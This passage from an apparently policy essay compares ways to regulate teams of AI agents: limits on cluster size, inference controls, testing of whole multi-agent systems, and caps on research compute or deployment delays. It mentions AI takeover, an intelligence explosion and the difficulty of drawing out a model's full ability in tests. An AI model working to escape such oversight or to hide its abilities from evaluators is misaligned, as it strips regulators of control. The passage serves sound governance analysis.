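Limits on cluster size would mainly affect very large teams. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, or about 1.6 × 10^16 per second. A thousand copies of a 100B model, each writing 100 tokens a second, would need at least 2 × 10^16 per second, so such a team would probably have to run in a monitored facility. A team of fifty small models would need far less compute. MIRI chose the 16-chip limit to prevent large training runs, and doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters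 that small.

Inside monitored facilities, the draft agreement allows inference on existing models, to preserve their economic value. Scher and colleagues would add controls on inference if a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running already existed. They warn that such controls would be more invasive. Inspectors might have to examine what customers' agents are doing, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk.

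*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests slowing AI development by requiring AI companies to spend around 70 percent of their compute on serving outside users. This would leave less compute for building the next model, which makes sense if the main danger is rapid improvement in the best models. But it could also lower the price of inference, which would make matters worse if the main danger is teams of models assembled by customers.

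### Testing the whole team

A regulator could also require tests of complete systems, including their prompts, tools and teammates. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest tasks the best groups of agents can do, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. According to IT之家, McCandlish likewise wants rules to account for what models can actually do and how much they speed up AI research.

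This is the only one of the five responses that would measure teamwork directly, but nobody can test every team. Twenty permitted models can form 1,540 possible teams of three, counting those with several copies of the same model. Four ways of arranging each team bring the total to 6,160, and changing prompts or adding tools would raise it further. Someone may also invent a better scaffold soon after the test.

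Testers could start by measuring one model's coverage over many attempts, which takes far fewer resources than testing teams. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, coverage was less than three points above the committee's score, so it gave a close upper estimate of what choosing better among the attempts could achieve. Coverage would not reveal an ability that appears only when agents build on one another's work. To detect that, testers would need to run some teams, preferably with the strongest known scaffolds and a mixture of specialists.

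MIRI objects to relying on such tests because they come after training. It also doubts that evaluators can get a model to show its full ability, and notes that evaluators often don't study how AI systems interact. These are good reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they apply less to a team of models already in use, since there is no training run left to stop and a test can still lead to restrictions on the finished system.

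The burden on harmless uses depends on who must do the testing. If every business had to test every arrangement of agents, small firms would probably give up on teams or ignore the rule. If the developers of widely used models did the testing instead, it would cost less and cover many more teams, but developers can't foresee every tool their customers will add.

### Rules for developers

The remaining option is to regulate the companies that build models. Training one model uses a small part of their compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, 10^26 costs roughly $100 million, or about 1 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest includes the cost of serving customers, running experiments and running the company's own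 agents, none of which a per-model cap would count.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would then cap the share that goes to making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AIs doing AI research. They don't expect the cap alone to prevent an AI takeover.

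Such a cap would cover one important kind of team, those that do AI research. If a company runs a thousand agents to design its next model, their inference counts as research compute, whether they are copies of one small model or a mixture of large ones. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the group has abilities that its members lack. The cap would also restrict harmless work, since a company might have to postpone research on a better medical model to stay within its share.

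Another proposal is to make companies wait, perhaps nine months, before using new models for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge caps on research compute to be about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap is clearly better for dealing with teams because it would limit their size. A delay depends on the age or ability of each model, so a company could still run a very large team of older models.

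Rules for developers can also spare small companies. Anthropic's 10^25 threshold is meant for large developers, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Sacks is not convinced that such a bill would stay limited to large developers. Auditors would also need extensive access to confidential work, and a government could misuse its power over what counts as acceptable research. Lifland and colleagues raise this concern about their own most ambitious proposal, which would have outside assessors judge how much risk each company creates.

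These rules would do little about a team that an outsider builds from models anyone can download. The company that trained the models may not know the team exists, and the inference runs on someone else's computers. The regulator would depend mostly on what the models could do before their release, both alone and in a group.
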